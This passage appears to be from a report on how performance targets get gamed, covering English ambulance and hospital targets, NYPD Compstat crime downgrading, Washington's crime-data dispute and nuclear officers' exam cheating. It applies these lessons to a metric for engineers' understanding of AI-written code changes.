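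Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of important work that the target doesn't measure. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Hospital records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Similarly, an engineer with a quiz next week might put off investigating a strange fault in an AI-built system because the fault won't be on the quiz.

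Fixing ratchet effects tends to worsen threshold effects, and vice versa. If everyone has the same pass mark, nobody needs to hide their ability, but the best engineers have no reason to learn more. Personal targets based on last year's score would push everyone to improve, but would also reward those who had deliberately scored low the year before.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services sort emergency calls by urgency. In the early 2000s, category A covered calls that might be immediately life-threatening, and the target was to reach 75% of them within eight minutes. The health authorities said this could save up to 1,800 people under 75 a year from dying of heart attacks. In Scottish data on cardiac arrests outside hospital, 6% of patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to go home. Researchers estimated that responses within eight or five minutes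 would raise this to between 8% and 10%.

The government introduced the target in 1996 and expected ambulance trusts to meet it by March 2001, but almost none did until it counted towards their star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin's figures show how many of the 31 or 32 trusts reached more than 75% of calls within eight minutes.

| | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
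| Category A calls (key target in the ratings from 2002) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Less urgent calls (no eight-minute target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast between the two rows suggests that the ratings caused the change, because a general improvement in ambulance services should also have speeded up responses to some less urgent calls. Trusts had a less important target for those calls, of 14 minutes in towns and 19 in the countryside, and the number of trusts meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04.

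#### Times recorded just under the line

Some of the reported improvement in category A was not real. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found that one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then examined the data for all English trusts. Without interference, the number of responses should decline unevenly as response time increases, with no jump at eight minutes. In some trusts, it rose to a spike at eight minutes and dropped sharply afterwards.

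To test whether a drop was too large to be chance, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. An actual number far below the prediction implied that staff had recorded slow responses as taking eight minutes or less. One trust had spikes at every whole minute, which the inspectors attributed to staff rounding the times they entered by hand, but a spike only at the target is much harder to explain innocently.

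About a third of trusts had corrected their response times, which improved their recorded performance by between 2% and 6%, according to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003). Small corrections can determine whether a trust meets its target. Suppose a trust receives 1,000 category A calls and reaches 700 of them within eight minutes. If staff change the recorded times of 50 slower responses to just under eight minutes, the result rises from 70% to 75% and the trust meets its target.

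The inspectorate's acting chief executive, Jocelyn Cornwell, said the most common causes were pressure on staff "to give the right answer" and misplaced loyalty to their organisation. Like the New York teachers who raised marks at the pass line, some of these staff may have thought they were helping.

#### When the clock started and which calls counted

A trust could also improve its figures without altering the recorded times, by starting the clock later. Officially, the clock started once the control room had established the details of the call and stopped when a crew or an approved first responder arrived, but trusts started it at different points. *Taking Healthcare to the Patient 2* (2011), a review by the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, reports that the 31 services of the mid-2000s did not measure the eight minutes in the same way.

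Trusts also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening emergencies, known as category A. These made up under 10% of emergency calls in some trusts and over 50% in others, so the trusts can't all have been using the same standard. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to fit the response time, but in 2003 the inspectors had firm evidence of this at only one trust.

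Three years later, whistle-blowers alerted the health service's fraud investigators to problems at one trust. Government auditors then checked all 31 trusts and found misreporting at six (Public Finance, *Trusts misreported response times*, 2006). At four of them, either someone had set the system to start the clock only after a detailed diagnosis, or the clocks on different computers did not match. At three, including one of those four, staff had mostly reclassified calls afterwards to suit the time achieved. The inspectorate had already caught at least three of the six altering times in 2002 and 2003. In response, the department required trusts to get approval before changing the software that recorded response times, and suppliers agreed to lock the systems so that trusts could not alter them.

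Bevan and Hamblin find the uncertainty about categories and clock starts more troubling than the corrected times. They also report that the first exposure changed little. At the ambulance trust in Wiltshire, one of the worst offenders in 2003, auditors found that control-room staff had manually altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. By then the trust had changed its leadership at least twice.

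Nobody routinely audited the data behind the ratings, a gap that Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". They recommend regular independent audits and some uncertainty about how and when monitoring will happen, as when drivers know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Bevan and Hood also favour random visits, because staff often tell visiting inspectors things that do not appear in the statistics. For a comprehension metric, this would mean talking to engineers as well as collecting their scores.

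Even with honest records, the eight-minute target would have caused problems. A common view among ambulance staff was that a crew who arrived after 8.01 minutes and saved the patient had failed. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, later found that trusts often sent more vehicles than a call needed in order to meet the target. According to Public Finance's *Millions of wasted ambulance journeys made to hit targets*, this led to millions of unnecessary journeys. A later redesign, described in Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening. It also added targets that ambulance services and hospitals had to meet together, such as a brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment for 90% of stroke patients within 180 minutes of the emergency call.

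### Patients removed from the waiting list

Hospitals were already adjusting figures before the star ratings were introduced. In 2001 the NHS had a maximum wait of 18 months for planned inpatient treatment, and hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list if they were too ill for an operation or unavailable for personal reasons. At the end of March 2001 there were 77,000 suspended patients, none of whom appeared in the published total.

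In December 2001 the National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* named nine trusts that had altered their lists improperly. Bevan and Hood say that the changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records and that three of the trusts had been making them for about three years or more. Some junior staff had followed procedures without knowing they were wrong, while other cases looked like deliberate manipulation. Four trusts found the problem themselves, and the other five cases came to light only after outside pressure. BBC News' *How the figures were fiddled* (2001) describes one trust that asked patients when they would be on holiday, offered them surgery in those weeks and suspended them from the waiting list when they declined.

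The waiting limit also affected the order of treatment. The National Audit Office questioned consultants (senior hospital doctors) in three specialties for its report *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS* (2001). One in five said that in 1999–2000 they had frequently treated patients out of clinical order to shorten their list or avoid breaching the 18-month limit. The waiting-time figures could be accurate even if a more urgent patient was waiting longer.

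To find more manipulation, the auditors asked the government to investigate 13 further trusts where more than 10% of patients were suspended and more than 2% had waited over a year. The review found manipulation at one of them, in Bath, and Public Finance's *Bath review casts doubt on waiting lists* (2002) reports that it found nothing suspicious at the other 12. Unusual figures helped investigators decide where to look, but treating them as proof would have meant condemning 12 trusts against which there was no evidence.

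The government then introduced spot checks and, according to Hansard (2002), the parliamentary record, warned that any manager who deliberately distorted waiting figures would face dismissal. In the first checks, auditors examined 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Most of the unreliable data therefore came from error, which an organisation has to rule out before it accuses anyone of cheating.

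### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Another target limited how long patients could spend in an accident and emergency department before staff admitted, transferred or discharged them. From 2004, the standard was that 98% of patients should leave within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments.

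Patient surveys provide a check on the trusts' figures, since patients gained nothing by overstating their hospital's speed. In 2004–05 trusts reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. The surveys confirm that waits became shorter but suggest that the official figure was too high. Some of the 19-point gap may come from patients' errors rather than false reporting, because people do not time their own visits accurately.

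Hospitals had several ways to look faster than they usually were. *Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) reports a British Medical Association survey about a week when the government was monitoring waits. Two-thirds of departments took temporary measures that week, and 56% of the first 100 consultants to reply said their department had used agency staff. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. Under a separate target, emergency patients had to have a bed within 12 hours of admission. Inspectors found that staff had moved trolleys into hallways and reclassified them as beds.

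Departures from emergency departments also peaked at four hours, though less sharply than ambulance responses did at eight minutes. This peak is harder to interpret because two different behaviours could have produced it. Staff might have written down a false time, or a doctor might have noticed that a patient had been there for three hours and fifty minutes and made a decision, which would have got the patient out of the department sooner.

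### The case that the targets worked

By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. England also met the eight-minute ambulance target on average from 2003. In the following years, ambulances in Scotland and Wales reached under 60% of category A calls within eight minutes, and those in Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. Wales responded to missing the target by lowering it to 65% and then to 60%.

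Propper and colleagues statistically compared hospital waits in England and Scotland in *Did 'targets and terror' reduce waiting times in England for hospital care?* (2008). Scotland had the same kind of health service but no star ratings, so its waits give some idea of what would have happened in England without them. Bevan and Hamblin count the study among several that together showed dramatic improvement in England while waits in Scotland and Wales at first got worse. Scotland left large numbers of waiting patients out of its published statistics, so the official figures probably understate England's advantage.

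England might have improved for other reasons, most obviously increased funding. Bevan and Hamblin cite research finding that total funding did not explain the differences within the United Kingdom. However, a comparison of five countries linked England's success to large increases in funding as well as to ambitious targets and strict performance management, so it is hard to say how much England would have improved with the ratings but without the extra money.

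There is also experimental evidence that publicity itself makes hospitals try harder to improve. Judith Hibbard and colleagues studied a report that ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin on quality of care. One group had its results published widely, a second received them privately and a third received nothing. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve. These hospitals did not lose or gain patients because of the report, and their managers had not expected them to, but they cared about their reputations. In Scotland, by contrast, the health service published clinical results in a form designed not to embarrass hospitals, and staff rarely used them.

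Bevan and Hamblin conclude from this evidence that if a performance measure gives nobody a reason to game it, people are unlikely to take it seriously enough to improve. They favour keeping the pressure on reputations and building in safeguards against gaming from the start. This is a strong argument for attaching some consequences to a comprehension metric. However, while a trust under public pressure could hire staff and buy ambulances, an engineer may have no comparable way to gain understanding quickly.

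#### Fewer deaths after shorter waits

Most of these comparisons depend on waiting times that the trusts recorded. Deaths are a better test of whether patients benefited. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the peak in departures at four hours to estimate how the emergency target affected patients. Their technique, bunching analysis, resembles the one Dee and colleagues applied to New York exam scores. The extra departures just before four hours and the shortfall afterwards indicate which waits the target shortened and by how much.

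The target cut the time that affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and 14% fewer of them died than would have otherwise. False departure times alone could not have reduced deaths.

The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved these patients. In the 2019 version of the study, Gruber and colleagues looked separately at patients with more and less severe conditions and at more and less crowded hospitals. Mortality fell more where waits had fallen more, but the size of the fall did not correspond to the increase in admissions. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, they say that this part of the analysis does not establish cause, although they think it strongly favours shorter waits as the explanation.

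New Zealand adopted a longer limit of six hours in 2009, and there too, hospitals gamed the target but also made real improvements. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* describes a way to detect false times. Among stays recorded as lasting between 360 and 369 minutes, about one in ten should be exactly 360. A much higher share suggests that staff were rounding down to meet the target. The Health Research Council of New Zealand reports that after the target began, fewer patients left before completing their care. Hospitals had reorganised how patients moved through them and invested in new facilities.

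#### How a gamed target can still do good

A reported improvement can be partly real and partly false. The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections added at most 6% to an ambulance trust's reported performance, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. If one trust had both the largest correction and the largest rise, roughly 14 points of its improvement would remain. Late clock starts and reclassified calls could reduce that further. But the London Ambulance Service raised its result from 40% to 75.1% after reforming its management and planning.

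The value of a real improvement depends on what it does for patients and what they lose elsewhere. The emergency target distorted medical decisions but still appears to have saved lives. The hospital that postponed eye appointments reduced waits for new patients, but some of its existing patients went blind. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin suggest checking how often crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve but this figure does not, someone should ask how the trust achieved its faster times.

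A company could learn something similar by recording how quickly its engineers diagnose real failures in AI-built systems. If quiz scores rose by 20 points, 5 of them through cheating, and diagnosis also became faster, the quiz would have been worth introducing. But the scores would still mislead an outsider who used them to judge whether staff understood a system well enough to oversee it. The hospital targets could succeed even with unreliable figures because their main purpose was to shorten waits, but a comprehension metric that a regulator uses as evidence also has to be accurate.

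### Validation and the waiting list in 2025 and 2026

The four-hour standard fell to 95% in 2010, and as of 2019 the NHS had last met it nationally in July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. Since 2008, the main standard for planned treatment has been a maximum wait of 18 weeks from referral to the start of treatment. In January 2025 the government promised to meet it for 92% of patients by March 2029.

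Hospitals can move towards that figure by treating people, or by checking their records and removing people who should not be on the list. The NHS calls this checking "validation", and in 2025 and 2026 critics questioned how much of the fall in England's waiting list came from it. The practice itself is legitimate, and the National Audit Office recommended in 2001 that every trust validate its lists at least every six months, because they included people who had moved, died or no longer wanted treatment. Montgomery (2026), in *It's the Data Wot Won It*, describes a check of all 559 people waiting for an assessment at an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) service in London. It found that 151 (27%) were unsuitable, for instance because they lived outside the area or already had a diagnosis.

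Removing long-waiting patients from the list improves the result whether or not the removals are correct. If a hospital has 1,000 patients on its list, 600 of whom have waited less than 18 weeks, removing 100 of those who have waited longer raises the share within the limit from 60% to 66.7% (600 out of 900) without anyone receiving treatment. Honest checking would often have this effect, since people who have waited longest have had the most time to move away or get treatment elsewhere. Nobody can tell honest checking from the improper suspensions of 2001 by looking at the total alone. Independent auditors could do so by contacting a random sample of the people removed and asking whether they still need care.

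## Police crime figures under Compstat

In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) began holding precinct commanders responsible for the crime figures in their areas, under a management system called Compstat. Officers could improve those figures by deciding that a case did not belong in the count, much as hospital staff did when they took patients off waiting lists. Investigators have confirmed that some officers did this. Misclassification can explain only a small part of the long and very large fall in serious crime in New York, but it can explain much or all of a change from one year to the next, and commanders had to answer for those changes.

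### How Compstat works

Compstat, short for "compare statistics", started under police commissioner William Bratton. A Manhattan Institute defence of the system describes weekly meetings where senior officers questioned commanders about crime in their precincts. Other public agencies copied the method for tasks such as improving public health and repairing roads. In a 2011 survey, 79% of the 166 police agencies that replied used Compstat.

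The most important figures covered seven serious offences, often called index crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (serious theft) and car theft. Commanders wanted these figures to fall, and their subordinates wrote the reports on which the figures were based.

### From a victim's complaint to the published figure

Reclassification means moving a case into a category that does not count against the person or unit being judged. Police can do this at several points, and a crime can also be left out of the figures before it is given a category.

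An officer first decides whether to write a report, and a crime without one does not enter the statistics, whatever the reason. One woman in a New York Times article, which Truthout republished, said nobody came to interview her or look for video from the many cameras nearby. She had assumed the police were lazy.

If the officer does write a report, the questions they ask affect what it contains. Another woman in the article believed someone had stolen her wallet in a coffee shop, but she could not prove it. The officer noted that nobody had bumped into her and recorded the wallet as lost property. Such cases are hard to check because this could have been an honest judgement.

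Police next decide how much the property was worth. In New York, theft becomes grand larceny above $1,000. *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (Martin, 2013) describes a desk officer who crossed out the values of stolen items to bring the total below that amount.

Police must also decide which offence to record. Martin mentions a lost-property report for a person who "lost" belongings after several people attacked them, which sounds like a robbery. Officers can also split one serious crime into several minor ones. Communities United for Police Reform's *New Evidence Emerges About Police Downgrading of Crimes* describes a case that police recorded as menacing, weapons possession and shoplifting instead of felony robbery.

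A supervisor then approves the report, but the entry can still change. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes how authorised users could alter the offence on an approved report without notifying the officer who wrote it. It also describes a supervisor who thought three calls concerned one event and told a dispatcher to file them under a single number. The calls concerned three separate burglaries, which the police recorded correctly only because the dispatcher asked about the instruction. Police can also cancel a recorded crime if they decide that no crime took place.

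Reclassified cases are still counted in another category, so an unusual rise in a minor category can be a sign of reclassification. The Village Voice found that lost-property reports in New York rose by 44% between 1997 and 2004. The criminologist Samuel Walker suspected that police were recording thefts as lost property, though people may simply have lost more things.

### What retired officers reported

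In September 2008, John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain, and Eli Silverman, a criminologist, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 1,200 retired officers ranked captain or higher, with help from the union that represents most of those ranks. They asked about pressure to reduce crime, pressure to keep records accurate, and changes to crime reports. About 500 replied. According to The New York Times, more than 100 said that the demand for yearly reductions had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate the statistics.

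A second survey, published in 2012, covered about 2,000 retired officers of all ranks. Those who had left before 1995 served as a baseline because they had little or no experience of Compstat. Eterno and Silverman (2012), in *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times*, concluded that manipulation was "widespread and systemic" and that most of it was recent. In HuffPost, they wrote that manipulation increased substantially after 2002.

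The NYPD disputed the first survey's findings and method. Officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and the union had its own disagreements with the department. The surveys also measured how many officers knew of manipulation, not how many reports were altered, so ten officers from the same precinct might all have remembered one case. The answers are good evidence that manipulation happened in many places, but they don't measure how much it lowered the recorded crime rate.

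### Schoolcraft's recordings

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded supervisors telling officers not to take crime reports. In October 2009 he described more than a dozen manipulated cases to NYPD investigators in a three-hour meeting. Three weeks later, according to The Village Voice's *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed*, his precinct commander and a deputy chief ordered officers to drag him from his apartment. He spent six days in a psychiatric ward against his will.

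The department's own investigators confirmed his account in June 2010, but the NYPD kept their report secret for nearly two years. The victims in the mishandled cases included a delivery man whom robbers had beaten bloody and a taxi driver robbed at gunpoint. The investigators concluded that there had been "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime" (Longreads, 2012).

The NYPD called the precinct an isolated case. It moved the commander and brought charges against him and four other supervisors for failing to take crime reports, according to The Village Voice's *Ray Kelly Appoints Former Federal Prosecutors to Investigate Crime Stats*. But DNAinfo (2015) reports that 19 officers in another precinct, in the Bronx, failed to process 55 complaints properly over four months in 2014.

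### Low error rates that leaned one way

In January 2011 Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to the Crime Reporting Review Committee. One died during the work, and the other two completed the report, which the NYPD released in July 2013. The committee could not compel evidence and relied on the department's own information, including audits from 2009 to 2011.

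Those audits were more thorough than anything the English health service had for its early star ratings. Twice a year, auditors arrived unannounced at each precinct and sampled 300 complaints. They compared the handwritten reports with the official records and phoned some of the victims, according to The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*. Police had misclassified only 1.6% of cases in 2010. The rate was 1.5% in 2011, according to *NYPD Officers Say They're Pressured to Keep Crime Stats Low* (Schuh, 2012).

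The department published its error rates but did not correct the crime totals. The committee estimated what the corrections would have been, and DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) lists the estimates for four offences.

| | Published change, 2009 to 2010 | Estimated change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
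| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections make the trend look worse. The committee estimated that 619 felony assaults were missing in 2009, out of more than 16,000, and 782 in 2010. If the same share had been missing in both years, the percentage change would have stayed the same, so the share must have grown in each of the four categories. That doesn't prove that officers undercounted deliberately, but random mistakes would be unlikely to make the trend look better in every category.

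A low overall error rate can also hide a large effect on serious crime. Suppose a city records 100,000 minor thefts and 40,000 serious ones, and 2% of the minor thefts should have been recorded as serious. Those 2,000 cases would add 5% to the serious total. According to Morganteen (2013), the committee found errors in categories such as lost property and petit larceny, which implied that New York had left more than 2,000 grand larcenies out of its 2009 total.

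The committee called the audit programme "robust" and "professional", but found that it mostly checked for accidental mistakes. There were few safeguards against officers who refused to write reports or supervisors who altered them before they entered the computer. When a reporter asked Kelly whether officers manipulated reports on purpose, he replied, "the answer is, from time to time yes."

Eterno and Silverman blamed pressure from above, but the officers and commanders the committee interviewed denied feeling any pressure to manipulate reports. Eterno objected that they all came from four precincts that the police department had chosen. The denials are also weak evidence because an officer who admitted to such pressure would have been accusing a superior. One officer did describe a ratchet effect, saying he might inflate crime figures near the end of the year so that his bosses would not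 expect too much of him later.

Error rates from different cities are hard to compare. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) found that police had misclassified 3.1% of a sample of assault-related reports. It compared each report's description with its offence code but did not check whether the description was true, so it could have missed misleading accounts written by officers. *A Performance Audit of the NOPD's UCR Reporting of Robbery* (New Orleans Office of Inspector General, 2014) found that 37% of the offences it tested were robberies that police had recorded as miscellaneous. This was a share of the tested reports, not of all robberies in the city.

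### How much of the fall could be false?

Investigators can check a figure that is easy to alter against one that is harder to alter. They usually use homicide, because a killing normally leaves a body and health officials keep their own records of deaths. New York had more than 2,200 murders in 1990 and fewer than 500 in 2009. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with death records and with insurers' records of stolen cars, and found that the police figures and the independent records had fallen together. Federal researchers found a similar decline in surveys that asked New Yorkers about crimes they had experienced, including those they had not reported to the police.

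Murder counts, insurance records and victim surveys each have gaps as checks on police figures. Murders could fall without an equal fall in burglary, insurance records cover only some crimes, and a survey may reach too few victims in one city to detect a small yearly change. Still, police supervisors could not have produced the same long decline in all three. Even the critics Eterno and Silverman agree that serious crime had declined very substantially, according to Allinson's (2012) review of their book, *The Crime Numbers Game*.

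How much the police figures might exaggerate a change in crime depends on what share of crimes they leave out at the beginning and end of the period. Moskos (2010), in *Juking the Stats*, points out that downgrading a constant share of crimes does not distort the trend. If the police record 90% of serious crimes every year, for example, recorded crime rises and falls at the same rate as real crime.

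The worst case for the police is that they recorded everything at the start and began to lose crimes later. If a share *m* of crimes is missing in the last year, then

True change = (1 + recorded change) ÷ (1 − *m*) − 1

The table applies this formula to a fall of 3% in a single year and to a long-term fall of 75%, roughly what New York reported for major felonies between 1993 and 2010.

| Share of crimes missing at the end | True change if the recorded fall is 75% | True change if the recorded fall is 3% |
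|---|---|---|
| None | −75.0% | −3.0% |
| 2% | −74.5% | −1.0% |
| 5% | −73.7% | +2.1% |
| 19% | −69.1% | +19.8% |

Officers would have had to hide three-quarters of all serious crime by the end to create the whole long-term fall, but only 3% to create a 3% fall. This difference matters because commanders at Compstat meetings had to explain recent changes, not the progress since 1993.

In 2026 Gothamist reported that the NYPD had added more than 900 crimes to its figures for April to June 2025. This small revision reduced the citywide fall in crime from the 3.4% first published to 0.5%. The department said that its figures change as new information emerges. That is a reasonable explanation for revisions in general, but the public had first heard of a much larger fall.

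### Crimes that never entered the records in England and Wales

New York's auditors sampled complaints that officers had already written down. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, instead examined over 8,000 reports of crime to the police and checked whether the police had recorded a crime. According to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, the police had failed to do so in 19% of cases, equivalent to more than 800,000 crimes a year.

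The failures were worse for some of the most serious offences. Police had failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, according to The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog*. Inspectors also found that police had wrongly cancelled the records of more than 200 rapes and more than 250 violent crimes.

The English figure of 19% and New York's 1.5% come from different stages of the process, so they don't show that English police were 12 times less accurate. New York's method could find a robbery recorded under the wrong heading, but it would miss one that nobody wrote down. New York's rate under the English method is unknown.

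The evidence on whether officers were under pressure to manipulate figures is mixed. HMIC rejected claims that they were, and said that it was not investigating the integrity of the police. But it surveyed more than 17,000 police officers and staff, and Public Sector Executive reports that 39% of those who decided how to record crimes mentioned performance and other pressures. The police chiefs' response, NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), named workload, "target culture", poor supervision and officers who did not understand the rules.

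James Patrick, an officer and whistleblower in London's Metropolitan Police, had already said that colleagues across the country massaged the figures. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority ruled that police crime data no longer met the standard for official statistics, according to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*. The data remained available, but the Authority had now warned readers that it was unreliable.

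### The dispute over Washington's figures

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department adopted parts of Compstat in 2002. In August 2025 President Donald Trump took temporary control of the department and accused the city of publishing fake crime numbers. Several inquiries followed, and people often argued as if the decline in crime and the manipulation of the figures could not both be real.

In December 2025, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), based on interviews with eight current and former district commanders. The report accused the DC police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressuring commanders to manipulate crime data and sometimes directing them to do so. Smith, who had recently announced that she would leave, has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. WTOP's *Bowser slams 'politically motivated' House committee report on DC crime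 data* reports that Mayor Muriel Bowser questioned the committee's motives and methods. Five days after the Republican report, the committee's Democrats replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which argued that crime had fallen significantly since 2023.

Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for Washington, also found that police had misclassified many reports. She decided that the conduct did not justify criminal charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*.

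The police department's own investigation ended in spring 2026 with a 554-page report, and the department proposed firing 13 senior officials as a result. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* says that investigators accused some of these officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. The investigators criticised Smith's treatment of her staff but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. On that point, the investigation supports the Republican report less than the proposed firings might suggest.

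Homicides in Washington have fallen every year since 2023, and NOTUS reports that police officers and close observers generally accept that the city has become much safer. The Democrats therefore had good evidence that violence had fallen, but the internal investigation also supports the allegation that some officials misclassified crimes. Homicide figures cannot show whether robberies and assaults fell as much as the police reported.

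Bowser asked the city's inspector general for another review, which examined the department's controls but did not test whether its past figures were accurate. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, notes that the inspector general's report did not indicate fraud or intent. However, some staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted.

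The main weakness was the lack of an independent check. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol service compared each offence with the officer's description and could send reports back. The department closed the unit without replacing it, leaving district commanders and their teams to do the checking. The computer system kept a log of edits, but nobody routinely reviewed it. The department agreed to create a new review unit and has restricted who can change reports.

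The department rejected one part of the inspector general's advice, to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports. It argued that differences are normal because call operators classify events after a brief phone conversation. The inspector general agreed that a difference did not prove an error, but wanted to find calls that were missing from the crime records or underrepresented in them. The English inspection supports the inspector general's view, because it found missing crimes by starting with what people had told the police.

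### Changes labelled "minor", "understood" or "human-reviewed"

A comprehension metric can depend on the same kind of judgement. Suppose a company wants a person to understand every major change that an AI system makes to its code, and lets the responsible engineers decide which changes are major. In one month, the engineers label 200 changes as major and understand 150 of them, so they score 75%. They then relabel 40 of the other 50 as minor. The score rises to 150 out of 160, or about 94%, although nobody understands more than before. The 40 changes may also escape further review, much as the police may stop investigating a robbery once they have recorded it as lost property.

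A strict definition of "minor" would leave less room for judgement, but engineers could still get around it. If the limit were 100 lines, they could split a 900-line change into ten 90-line changes, all of which would count as minor.

An auditor who checked only the major changes would find none of the 40 that the engineers had relabelled. A random sample of 100 from the 840 minor changes would contain about five of them on average. The auditor should start from a complete log of software changes, because a list of reviews would omit unreviewed changes. The auditor would also have to question the engineer about changes marked "understood", since the label records only what someone decided.

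People whose results depend on the labels should not have the final say over them. If someone changes a label after approval, the system should record the reason and notify the original reviewer. A company could also publish the number of changes under each label, so that a sudden increase in "minor" changes would prompt questions, as the rise in lost-property reports did in New York.

How quickly engineers diagnose real failures could be used to check both these labels and quiz scores, because serious failures that customers notice are as hard to relabel as homicides. But a company may have only a few such failures a year, too few to show whether a three-point rise in this quarter's quiz score was real.

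## Exam cheating among US nuclear missile officers and naval reactor instructors

In early 2014 the US Air Force and the US Navy each discovered that people who operated nuclear systems had been sharing answers to written exams. Both services used these exams to check that operators understood how to run dangerous equipment, but neither discovered the cheating from the scores. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where commanders expected perfect scores, missile officers texted each other answers for about two years. At a naval training site in Charleston, South Carolina, sailors used a stolen file of answers for at least seven years.

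### Monthly tests and the demand for perfection

Malmstrom's 341st Missile Wing was responsible for 150 of the country's 450 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Its launch officers, or missileers, were typically aged 22 to 27 and worked in pairs on 24-hour shifts in underground control centres. Each pair was responsible for ten missiles. They took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The cheating scandal centred on one of these, the T-1, which covered classified procedures for targeting and launching the missiles.

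The pass mark was 90%, so an officer could get three questions out of 30 wrong, but few officers felt safe with that score. Lieutenant Daniel Sharp, who served at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, recalls in Michigan Public's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* (2014) that a score of 90 made him "a D student" in his superiors' eyes. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James heard similar accounts at all three missile bases. She said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James* (2014) that commanders were using the scores as the main, and sometimes the only, basis for promotion.

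Commanders had little besides test scores by which to judge missile officers. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis written at the Air Force's university, points out that a successful shift in a missile control centre has no visible result. Supervisors noticed officers only when the officers made mistakes, and test scores were an easy way to rank them. Commanders also wanted high average scores to show that their units were ready for outside inspections, because a failed inspection often ended a commander's career.

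The scores also ranked people poorly. When almost everyone in a squadron gets 30 out of 30, an officer who misreads one question drops below colleagues who may know less. Many missileers also told investigators that the tests rewarded finding minor details in the manuals and were a poor measure of how well someone could do the job.

The tests were originally part of monthly training meant to keep officers' skills fresh between formal qualifications, which each lasted 12 months. But investigators found that commanders and crews had come to treat every test as a new certification. Officers therefore could not safely make mistakes and learn from them, and many saw admitting a weakness as a risk to their careers.

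### How the answers circulated

The Air Force found the cheating by accident, when a drug inquiry that began with two officers at a base in California led military investigators to test material on the phones of missileers at Malmstrom. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) reports that James announced the discovery on 15 January 2014 and said 34 officers were involved. The number changed several times over the next ten weeks, partly because investigators found more people and partly because officials were counting different things.

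| When | Officers | Who was included |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2014 | 34 | One who had sent answers, 16 who had received them from that officer, and 17 who came forward |
| 30 January | 92 | Everyone suspected of cheating or of knowing about it, with about 40 suspected of direct involvement |
| Investigation report, February | 88 | Cases the investigators reviewed, of which they substantiated 79 and dismissed nine |
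| 27 March | 100 | Everyone implicated by then, including the nine whom investigators had cleared and nine whose cases had stayed with criminal investigators |

According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of the 79 officers with substantiated cases had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it. Direct involvement was therefore much more common than the Air Force had suspected in January.

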